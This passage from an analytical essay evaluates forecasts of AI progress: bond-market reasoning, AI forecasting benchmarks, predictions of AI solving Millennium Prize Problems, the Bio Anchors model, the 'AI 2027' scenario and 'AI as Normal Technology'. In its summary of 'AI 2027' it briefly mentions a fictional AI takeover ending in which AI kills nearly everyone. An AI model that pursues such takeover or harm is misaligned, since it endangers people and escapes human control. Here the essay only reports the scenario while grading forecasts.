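Here *r* is the real interest rate (after inflation), *ρ* is ordinary impatience, *h* is the yearly chance that everyone dies, and *g* is the expected growth of people's spending. *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer, and economists often set it near 1.

If impatience is 1%, growth is 1.5%, *θ* is 1 and nobody expects extinction, the real interest rate is 2.5%. If people came to expect growth of 10% a year because of AI, they would see less need to save for a richer future, and the rate would rise to 11%. If they instead expected a 5% chance of extinction each year, they would see less point in saving, and the rate would rise to 7.5%. Expecting either a good or a bad outcome raises the rate, so the method can be used without knowing which one investors expect.

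When the three economists wrote, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid roughly 1.5%. They concluded that investors did not expect AI to transform the economy or destroy humanity in the coming decades. Either investors were wrong, and people who knew better could profit, or the people predicting advanced AI soon were wrong.

Perhaps the critics' most damaging reply is that investors may not be able to profit in the way the argument requires. Someone who expects higher rates can bet against long-term bonds, but makes money only when other investors come to expect them too. If that happens shortly before a catastrophe, the winnings arrive too late to spend, as with the extinction contract. Borrowing to spend now avoids this problem, but banks limit how much any person can borrow, and a few thousand worried people cannot move a market worth trillions of dollars.

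Another objection is that people who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, so that they own part of the economy when their wages disappear, and this would push interest rates down. The equation also describes bondholders' spending, and AI could multiply output without making most bondholders much richer.

Real rates respond to many other things. The 30-year rate had passed 2% by 2025, which could reflect investors' expectations about AI or, equally well, heavy government borrowing. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), which measured bond yields around the release of major models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard equation, that would mean the releases led investors to expect slower growth or a lower chance of extreme outcomes. The models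 may have disappointed them, but it is hard to believe that every dip in yields reflected a considered judgment about AI.

Interest rates in 2023 are good evidence that most investors were not planning for an AI transformation, but weaker evidence that none was coming. Bond investors have no tested record of forecasting a technology 30 years ahead, and AI researchers and superforecasters were underestimating AI at about the same time.

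### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems may soon produce most forecasts, since they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. The ongoing test ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were no longer distinguishably worse than superforecasters. Cassi's system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

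A computer generates half of the test's questions from databases, on topics such as share prices or armed conflicts, and AI systems matched superforecasters on these in May. The other questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July, Cassi's system became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on them. The difference in overall accuracy had a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi and 0.14 to 0.16 for the others, so the data are consistent with equal accuracy but do not establish it.

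The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024. The institute estimates statistically how they would have done on newer questions, and acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects strongly in *Not So Fast*. It has an obvious interest, but its points are reasonable. In 2024 the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update often. Some "market" questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, need little judgment about unfamiliar events.

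Good Judgment's most important objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. The institute had earlier found that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices included in its instructions. It is unclear whether the newest systems do this. A system that mostly repeats market prices will match the market's accuracy on elections and interest rates, but it will also repeat the market's misleading prices on long-run AI risk.

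Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by holding new contests in which ten of its best forecasters, called Pros, answer the same questions as developers' bots. The table shows the average score of a team of the ten best bots against the Pros. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros won.

| Season | Bots' score against Pros |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | −11.3 |
| Autumn 2024 | −8.9 |
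| Early 2025 | −17.7 |
| Spring 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap, so it is effectively a tie, although four of the ten Pros beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the ten best, at −12.08. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August, including first, in a separate Metaculus contest open to the public. De Neufville works with one of the companies that build these agents.

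Neither result shows that AI systems can forecast AI. Metaculus lists AI among the subjects of its bot contests, but the scores above combine it with geopolitics, health and other subjects. ForecastBench's generated questions draw on databases of conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia pages, and forecasting these is very different from forecasting what next year's models will be able to do.

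The evidence on AI questions is discouraging. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and OpenAI published a solution in September. One such surprise is weak evidence, but it fits the pattern in the Metaculus and Hypermind benchmark forecasts.

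Policymakers would also want conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a serious accident with and without a government requirement for outside testing. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now testing them on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see how the result differs.

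## Forecasts of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 as important questions that mathematicians had long failed to solve. By 2025 they had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

Before AI solved two Millennium Prize Problems in the autumn of 2026, experts, superforecasters, users of two forecasting sites and the head of an AI company had all predicted when it would solve one. Few questions about AI allow such a direct comparison of forecasters, although they did not all define a solution in the same way.

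### The forecasts

Murphy and colleagues asked their expert panel about AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the question's exact wording and the figures for 2030. Metaculus asked about AI working alone in *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), as did Manifold in *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave a date instead of a probability.

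| Who and when | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, 2025 | AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem", and the Clay Institute accepts the solution | 20.4% by 2030, 60% by 2040 (medians) |
| Superforecasters, 2025 | the same | 20.5% by 2030 (median) |
| Metaculus, question opened October 2024 | an AI system "operating independently" settles a problem, and "a peer-reviewed mathematics journal" publishes the result | median December 2035, with 26.5% before 2030 |
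| Manifold, July 2025 | "Artificial Intelligence" will "solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030", with no mathematical ideas from people, and either a peer-reviewed journal or the Clay Institute accepts the proof | 31% |
| Demis Hassabis, January 2025 | Google DeepMind has a solution | within a year to a year and a half |

The experts disagreed widely about 2040. A quarter of them gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

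Manifold's 31% was not very firm either. Two Manifold markets shared the title *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* At around the same time, one gave 31% to the years 2025 to 2029 and the other gave 55%. Each had only about 50 traders, and play money evidently gave them too little incentive to close the gap. A third market, *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*, stood at 24% in April 2025. Its title gave a deadline of the end of 2028, but a trader pointed out that the market closed a year earlier. Others asked how much human help would disqualify a proof and got no general answer.

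In about November 2025, 230 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 38% chance of "yes" on isinlor's question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). Much smaller groups expected a person or an AI to solve the next problem in September 2031 and the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in December 2059.

Hassabis's remark circulated mostly second-hand. According to the description of Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, he told the German newspaper *Die Zeit* in a January 2025 interview that DeepMind would have a solution in the next year to year and a half. The superforecaster interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute remembered him saying, less firmly, that DeepMind "might" be a year and a half away. In both versions, the year and a half ended in about July 2026.

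### Two solutions in autumn 2026

OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026. The problem asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit, even when the motion starts smoothly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that they can, in a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force. The official problem has four versions, and the proof settles the two that allow such a force.

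OpenAI had begun training a new internal model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and they set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. About 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof by 5 September, about 88 hours after the start. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, estimates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) that the output from all the agents would have cost $15 million at the public prices of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, fifteen times the $1 million prize.

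On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with the company's model Claude. Loupia (2026), in *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l'hypothèse de Riemann*, reported the next day that several specialists had checked the proof with software and found no errors, though none of them yet understood it. The announcement came 33 years before the date forecast on Metaculus.

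Forecasters had reason to revise their estimates before September. AI systems moved on to harder problems after winning Olympiad gold in mid-2025, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Fortune (2026) described these results in a July article about another one, by Alpöge and Claude, on the Jacobian conjecture. But the forecasts seem to have moved little. By about November 2025, the Metaculus median had shifted by only six months, to June 2035. The 5% forecast for 2026 that Alexander reported dates from the summer of 2026, after the Erdős result.

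Forecasters could not have known about a model that started training in late August, but they could have learned from Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* that mathematicians saw the Euler equations as the natural path to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's agents took that path, but the company published both results together, so the Euler result gave outsiders no warning that a Navier–Stokes result was coming.

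### How one superforecaster reached 40%

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster and co-author of the panel's first report, gave AI a 2% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The 2030 figure was about twice either group's median.

Mayland first considered the phrase "substantially assist", which sounded subjective but was defined in the rules. Five mathematicians who specialise in the problem would have to agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without the AI. Mayland still allowed for some forecasters reading the phrase more loosely.

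The definition of "solved" mattered more. It required the Clay Institute to have recognised a solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. A solution could therefore count by the end of 2027 only if it had been published by the end of 2025. Mayland considered that very unlikely and so forecast 2%. Mayland was pleased to find this detail because it justified a forecast near zero, which would probably earn a good Brier score.

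For the base rate, Mayland next reckoned that the seven problems had existed for about 100 years on average and that mathematicians had solved one, which is one solution per 700 "problem-years". Six open problems over five years make 30 problem-years, which gives about a 4% chance of a solution by 2030. Mayland did not do this last calculation in the interview, but it means that little of the 40% can have come from history. A trader commenting on Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved* had used the same method with different figures and got 9%.

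Mayland didn't consider AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks conclusive. The hardest FrontierMath questions resemble the prize problems more than Olympiad questions do, but the prize problems require deep thought over much longer periods. Mayland also tried not to assume that what is hard for people must be hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed decades ago that computers often do well at calculations people find difficult and badly at physical tasks people find simple.

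Hassabis's remark influenced Mayland's forecast most. Mayland had to judge whether Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was exaggerating, and described this part of forecasting as being a "bullshit filter". For the 2040 forecast, Mayland also saw a good chance of extremely powerful AI by then.

Finally, Mayland did a pre-mortem, which means imagining that the forecast had turned out wrong and asking why. Mayland might have trusted AI hype too much, or overestimated how hard the problems are for a machine. Mayland thought the second more likely, since DeepMind was already using AI on the problem and the AI would not get worse.

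Mayland was surprised that the other forecasters' numbers were so much lower. Some of them might not have seen the DeepMind remark, or they might have given lower numbers because of the Clay Institute's rules.

### When the proofs could count

Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), the two-year wait starts when a "qualifying outlet", normally a refereed journal, publishes the solution, not when a company announces it on its website. Mathematicians around the world must also generally accept the solution, and a committee appointed by the institute then examines it.

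The institute can relax its conditions for journals if experts advise that a solution is probably correct. If it went as far as treating the online releases as publication, the wait would end in September 2028 for Navier–Stokes and November 2028 for Riemann. If a journal takes a year to referee each proof, those dates become September and November 2029, and the committee needs time after that. Mayland noted that seven years passed between the publication of Perelman's proof and the institute's decision. A similar delay would put a decision in late 2033 at the earliest.

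So the panel's question will almost certainly resolve as "no" for 2027. Mayland's 2% will then have a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004, even though AI solved two of the problems more than a year before the deadline. Anyone who took the 2% as a forecast of what AI could do would have been badly misled.

It is still an open question whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. In December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the Riemann hypothesis the "most classical and compelling" of its challenges. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that a computer check is not enough for the prize, because mathematicians must also understand the proof.

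The institute may also decline to make an award if it cannot settle who deserves one. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge on related equations for almost a year, partly using OpenAI's own tools. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products improved its models. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, and the institute does not take claims.

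### Doubt about AI or about the rule

Because of the waiting rule, even a forecaster who expected a solution soon could give a low probability for 2030. This might explain some of the panel's low figure.

Allowing a year for refereeing and two years of waiting, a proof had to be public by about the end of 2027 to count by the end of 2030. The panel's 20.4% would therefore cover about two and a half years from mid-2025. If a proof was equally likely to arrive at any time in that period, the panel's forecast implied about a 10% chance of one by September 2026, when one did arrive. Mayland's 40% implied about 21%. The Manifold question required peer review but no two-year wait, so its 31% covered about three and a half years and implied about 12% by September 2026.

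After this adjustment, the panel and Manifold nearly agree. The rule may explain much of the difference between 20% and 31%, though Manifold's requirement that the proof use no human ideas probably lowered its price too. The rule doesn't explain why both figures were low. If the experts ignored it, their 20.4% covered five and a half years and implied only about 5% by September 2026. Most forecasters probably expected AI to improve over time and so gave the first fourteen months an even lower probability than these figures suggest.

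The forecasts for 2040 give a clearer measure of how much experts doubted AI's ability, because the wait and the refereeing take up only about three of the fifteen years. A quarter of the experts still gave a probability below 30%. Some may have expected a very long delay at the Clay Institute, but the low forecasts probably mostly reflected doubt that AI could solve such a problem.

### What Hassabis's remark is worth

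Hassabis's prediction was closer than any of the crowd forecasts. OpenAI's agents found their proof about two months after the end of the period he had given, when the Metaculus median date was still about nine years away. Mayland, who gave Hassabis's remark the most weight, also did better than the typical panel member.

But if Hassabis meant that DeepMind would solve a problem, his prediction failed. DeepMind was working on Navier–Stokes with Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, and others. Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems* (2025) reported significant progress by a team that included DeepMind researchers, but no solution. The Manifold market about their project showed a probability of 22%, then 13% in a later copy of the page. On 26 August 2026, less than two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, a Brown University profile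 of Gómez-Serrano (2026) still presented AI as only a potential way forward.

Hassabis may have had a good sense of how quickly AI was improving at mathematics in general. Or he may have been too optimistic about one project, and a rival's success made the date look right. We cannot tell which from the remark alone.

The remark also gets attention now because a solution arrived. Leaders of AI companies make many bold predictions, and some have already failed. Someone who makes ten independent predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true, has about a 65% chance of getting at least one right. To learn how reliable such remarks are, someone would have to record them all when they are made and count the failures as well as the successes. Until then, Mayland's response to the remark, raising the forecast substantially but only to 40%, seems reasonable.

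Company staff had a clearer advantage over the public in the last few weeks. Buckmaster and Alpöge had their breakthrough on 15 August, according to Willison, and OpenAI had heard about it by 1 September, a week before the public did. But OpenAI's researchers wrongly believed that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes, and learned only after finishing their own proof that the pair had solved a version of the Euler problem.

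## Think-tank models and scenarios of advanced AI

Think tanks that study advanced AI usually publish the inputs and steps from which they derive a date for its arrival, whereas anyone can enter "40% by 2030" on a forecasting site without explaining how it would happen. Some think tanks also run experiments, as RAND did on biological weapons, but their best-known judgments about when advanced AI will arrive come from models and scenarios written by a few people. Most of the dates are still in the future, but many of the inputs and early steps can already be checked.

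### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Later writers mostly treat the result as a date for AGI. The calculation has four inputs:

- how much computation the training needs, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic
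- how fast the price of computation falls
- how fast spending on the largest training runs grows
- how fast algorithms improve, so that the same computation produces a better system

Multiplying the last three gives the growth in "effective computation". Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, took about 10²³ FLOP. The forecast date is the year when effective computation, starting from that level, reaches the requirement.

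Nobody knew how much computation was required, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses, called anchors, based on biology. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and varied the length of the tasks the AI would have to learn to plan, from seconds to years. Another added up the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history, nearly all of it in tiny worms called nematodes. The median date was in the early 2050s. By 2022 Cotra had moved it to 2040.

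Scott Alexander reviewed the inputs in his 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, relying on John Crox's comparison with Epoch AI's data.

| Growth per year | Cotra's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in the largest training runs | ×2.8 | ×3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | ×1.3 | ×3.0 |
| Effective computation | ×3.6 | ×10.7 |

(The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3.) Cotra's forecasts of spending and prices were close, even though she wrote before the boom in data centres. About three-quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, came from algorithmic efficiency.

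A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion (10¹²) times the effective computation of GPT-3. If effective computation grows by a factor *g* each year, that takes 12 / log₁₀ *g* years. This is about 22 years, or 2042, if *g* is 3.6, and about 12 years, or 2032, if *g* is 10.7. Making the requirement ten times larger adds only one or two years. A modest change in the growth rate moves the date much further than that, although much of the criticism was about the odd-looking anchors.

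Cotra admitted to spending less time on algorithms than on any other input. The main source, a study of image recognition, found that by 2019 researchers could match a well-known 2012 system with 44 times less computation, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at an image benchmark but not at a system that nobody has built. The argument was reasonable but moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Keeping the study's figure in the simplified calculation would have given 2038. Later research found that efficiency gains differ about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching the 2012 system was an easy task.

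Some critics noticed the problem early. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist pointed out that an elaborate model could depend on one or two weakly supported numbers, such as the efficiency of algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, objected that Cotra had entered some key inputs as single values instead of ranges, which made the final forecast too confident. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance that advanced AI would arrive as early as many researchers now expect.

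AGI has not arrived, so Alexander's retrospective can only compare Cotra's date with what people expect today. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030, which matches current opinion, according to Astral Codex Ten. But current opinion comes partly from people who used the same model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the "AI 2027" project, praised the model but replaced its biological anchors with personal estimates of the requirement, according to *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*. By November 2020, Kokotajlo already expected roughly 2030.

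The simplified calculation also gives 2032 if growth stays at Cotra's 3.6 and the requirement falls from a trillion times GPT-3 to about three million times, so the same framework can produce almost any date. Crox's correction deserves more trust than lowering the requirement does, because Epoch AI estimated the growth rates from data and nobody has measured the requirement.

### From "What 2026 Looks Like" to "AI 2027"

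Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like", published in August 2021, is a year-by-year story about AI that ends in 2026, so nearly all of it can now be graded. It predicted that companies would turn large models into chatbots in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and that AI assistants would become common in 2026, which was also about right. It predicted expert-level play in the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, which was too late, since Meta's Cicero ranked among the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022. It was least accurate on politics. It predicted that AI propaganda and censorship would divide the internet into hostile territories, but AI propaganda has so far had much less effect than that.

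Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the essay could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. That judgment seems fair, though it comes from a co-author of the sequel. People also remember the essay, like Hassabis's remark about the Millennium Prize Problems, because it did well.

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the essay. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published the sequel, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over coding in early 2027 and then speeds up research until the company has superintelligence by the end of that year. In one of the two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. The stated goal of the scenario was predictive accuracy.

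Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the first months of the story with events.

| Prediction | "AI 2027" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

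The best SWE-bench score was 72% when the scenario came out, so the actual gain by mid-2025 was about a fifth of the predicted gain.

To combine such results, the authors estimated the pace of each measure as a share of the pace in the scenario. They put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. An equal average of all 15 predictions would have given 75%, and the median 84%, but seven of the predictions concerned computing power, and the authors did not want those to dominate the result. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall figure to about 75%. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check in autumn 2025, found the mid-2025 predictions only about a month late, but noted that these were the easiest to verify.

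The authors judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace. For example, AI agents did become useful to programmers in 2025 while remaining unreliable. But the authors acknowledge that some of the statements they graded, such as the description of how companies train models to follow a written specification, were already true when the scenario came out.

The predictions for 2026 have had mixed results. The scenario predicted that AI would automate much of coding early in the year, which was close, and that the Chinese government would merge the research of China's AI companies by mid-year, which has not happened. It put the leading company's annualised revenue at $55 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in July, so at least one of them has almost certainly exceeded $55 billion. The original timeline model implied an 80% time horizon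 of about three working weeks by the end of the year. In November the best models reached about one week, probably at a 50% rather than an 80% success rate, so that prediction looks too high.

### What was inside the timeline model

*AI 2027* supported its dates with a computer model that forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding work of an AI researcher 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, examined the model's code and found several problems, the most serious of which concerned the shape of a curve.

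One method started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. In about 40% of simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for all future doublings is then:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or a billionth of a second. A Reddit user changed the starting value to 15 nanoseconds, which is far too low, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035, so the result depended very little on what AI systems could do.

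The other simulations mostly used a curve that the authors called exponential, but they assumed that AI would speed up AI research, which made that curve steeper too. titotal applied this assumption to earlier years and found that it implied progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI was speeding up progress in algorithms by only 3% to 30%.

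The authors preferred a second method, which appeared to extrapolate scores on the benchmark RE-Bench. The code instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgment. Titotal at first called the write-up false on this point, then apologised after finding that a table had disclosed those dates. Titotal still considered the write-up misleading. The authors had also widely shared a graph as the scenario's prediction, but it came from neither method.

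The data could not have shown which curve was right. METR had published only 11 data points, and titotal drew six curves that arguably fit them. Depending on the curve, the forecast for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that several criticisms were correct, including the one about the graph, and paid titotal $500 for finding the errors. They defended the accelerating curve by arguing that, past some point, longer tasks are not much harder, so an AI that can do a hundred-year project probably needs few new skills for a thousand-year one. But they accepted that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. They argued that no model could include every important factor and still test each one against data, and that theirs was the least bad available.

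The last argument is weaker than it sounds, because a model can be the best available and still deserve little weight, and METR's plain extrapolation was an alternative that required far fewer guesses. But publishing the code did let readers replace the guesses they disliked. *The practical value of flawed models* reports setting the chance of the accelerating curve to about zero even before reading titotal's critique. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, that change made a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 much less likely, but the probability stayed above 10%.

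### Revisions in both directions

Lifland's median date for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 by July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model and a METR trial in which AI slowed programmers down. The dates below are from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, except in the last row, which applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

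| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when "AI 2027" came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

When the scenario came out, both authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but neither had a median of 2027. The most likely year can be well before the median if the remaining probability is spread over many later years. In January 2026, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with newer medians and reported a much larger delay than either author had announced.

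A detailed story also tends to sound more probable than it is. Ten independent details that each have an 80% chance of being right have only an 11% chance of all being right. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team accepted this trade-off because a specific hypothesis can be valuable even if it is unlikely. That is a good reason to write a scenario, but its readers need to know how likely it is. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks.

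The revisions provide some evidence of how well the authors forecast. If a forecast already reflects everything its author knows, nobody should be able to predict whether the next revision will be earlier or later. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which suggests that Lifland was reacting too slowly to the evidence. Since then, both authors have moved their forecasts earlier at some times and later at others, which is a better sign.

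The largest recent change came in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's private information. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7, which they put five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario.

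The scenario had AI multiplying the pace of software research by 1.9 at the end of 2026. Its original model averaged that with growth in computing power, which AI did not accelerate, so the overall multiplier would be about 1.45. An estimate of 1.7 is clearly ahead of that. But if the true speed-up is at the bottom of METR's range, AI's share of it would be only about 1.2, and actual progress would be behind the scenario.

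The update reports that all its authors now expect an AI in 2027 that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers, if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 by November below 4%.

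They responded by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027 for the AI researcher. This is a standard technique, but when so few simulations match, the result depends on the unusual assumptions those few share. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's data, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it appears. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot check the main reason for the revision.

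Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether accelerating curves predicted unseen data better than straight lines, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Epoch attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This is separate evidence that AI progress has sped up, but not necessarily evidence of the feedback loop that a 2027 date depends on.

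### A small circle

Many of the people who make and grade these forecasts know each other. Cotra now works at METR and wrote *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), which argues that a simple extrapolation of METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra did not work on the METR report or see its redacted parts. Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on the post. Alexander helped write "AI 2027" and wrote the retrospective on Cotra's model. Open Philanthropy, which employed Cotra, paid for one of the Metaculus tournaments and has funded Epoch AI, whose data Crox used to correct the model.

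When Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland all move their forecasts earlier in the same week after reading the same report, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers. This doesn't make their work wrong, and people in a small field will inevitably read each other's drafts.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known opposing view comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who also argue against using extinction probabilities in policy. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, 12 days after "AI 2027". They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people stayed in control. They object to treating AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own.

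The essay's clearest testable claim is that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting claim still holds, but barely, since the best bots effectively tied with Metaculus's Pros in the summer of 2026.

Another claim is that AI will change society only as fast as people and organisations can adapt, however quickly the technology improves. The evidence so far is mostly consistent with this. METR's benchmark results greatly overstate how much office work AI can complete at OpenAI and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic's $100 billion in annualised revenue is very large for such young companies, but it is only about 0.3% of the American economy. But if revenue keeps growing at the recent rate for a few more years,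 adoption will be hard to call slow.

Other parts of the argument are harder to grade. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warn that readers who accepted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood it. This is consistent, since their view concerns adoption more than ability, but it also means that an impressive model need not count against them. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calls the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. Without an agreed definition of a discontinuity, critics could say that one has already begun at Anthropic, and supporters could reply that a doubling of one company's research speed does not qualify.

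Narayanan claims that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. If a company announces in 2027 that it has an AI that can replace its researchers, employment over the following two or three years will show whether he was right.

The position has also moved closer to the other side's. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, want more evidence on whether it can improve itself, and maintain that human and organisational change will set the pace. Many of their other statements are recommendations, such as that societies should invest more in resilience, so no outcome could prove them right or wrong.

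So far "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" can both look fairly accurate, because most of the scenario's graded predictions concern benchmarks, computing power and company finances, whereas the essay mainly concerns people and organisations outside AI companies. The 2022 tournament's economic questions for 2030 would be a much better test of which is right.

### Useful models with wrong dates

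Cotra's 2020 date looks too late today, but it should be judged against the other available forecasts. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2022 gave even odds that machines could do every task by about 2060. Cotra's median was several years earlier than that in 2020 and about twenty years earlier by 2022. If AGI arrives in the next decade, Cotra's forecasts will have been less badly wrong than the surveys.

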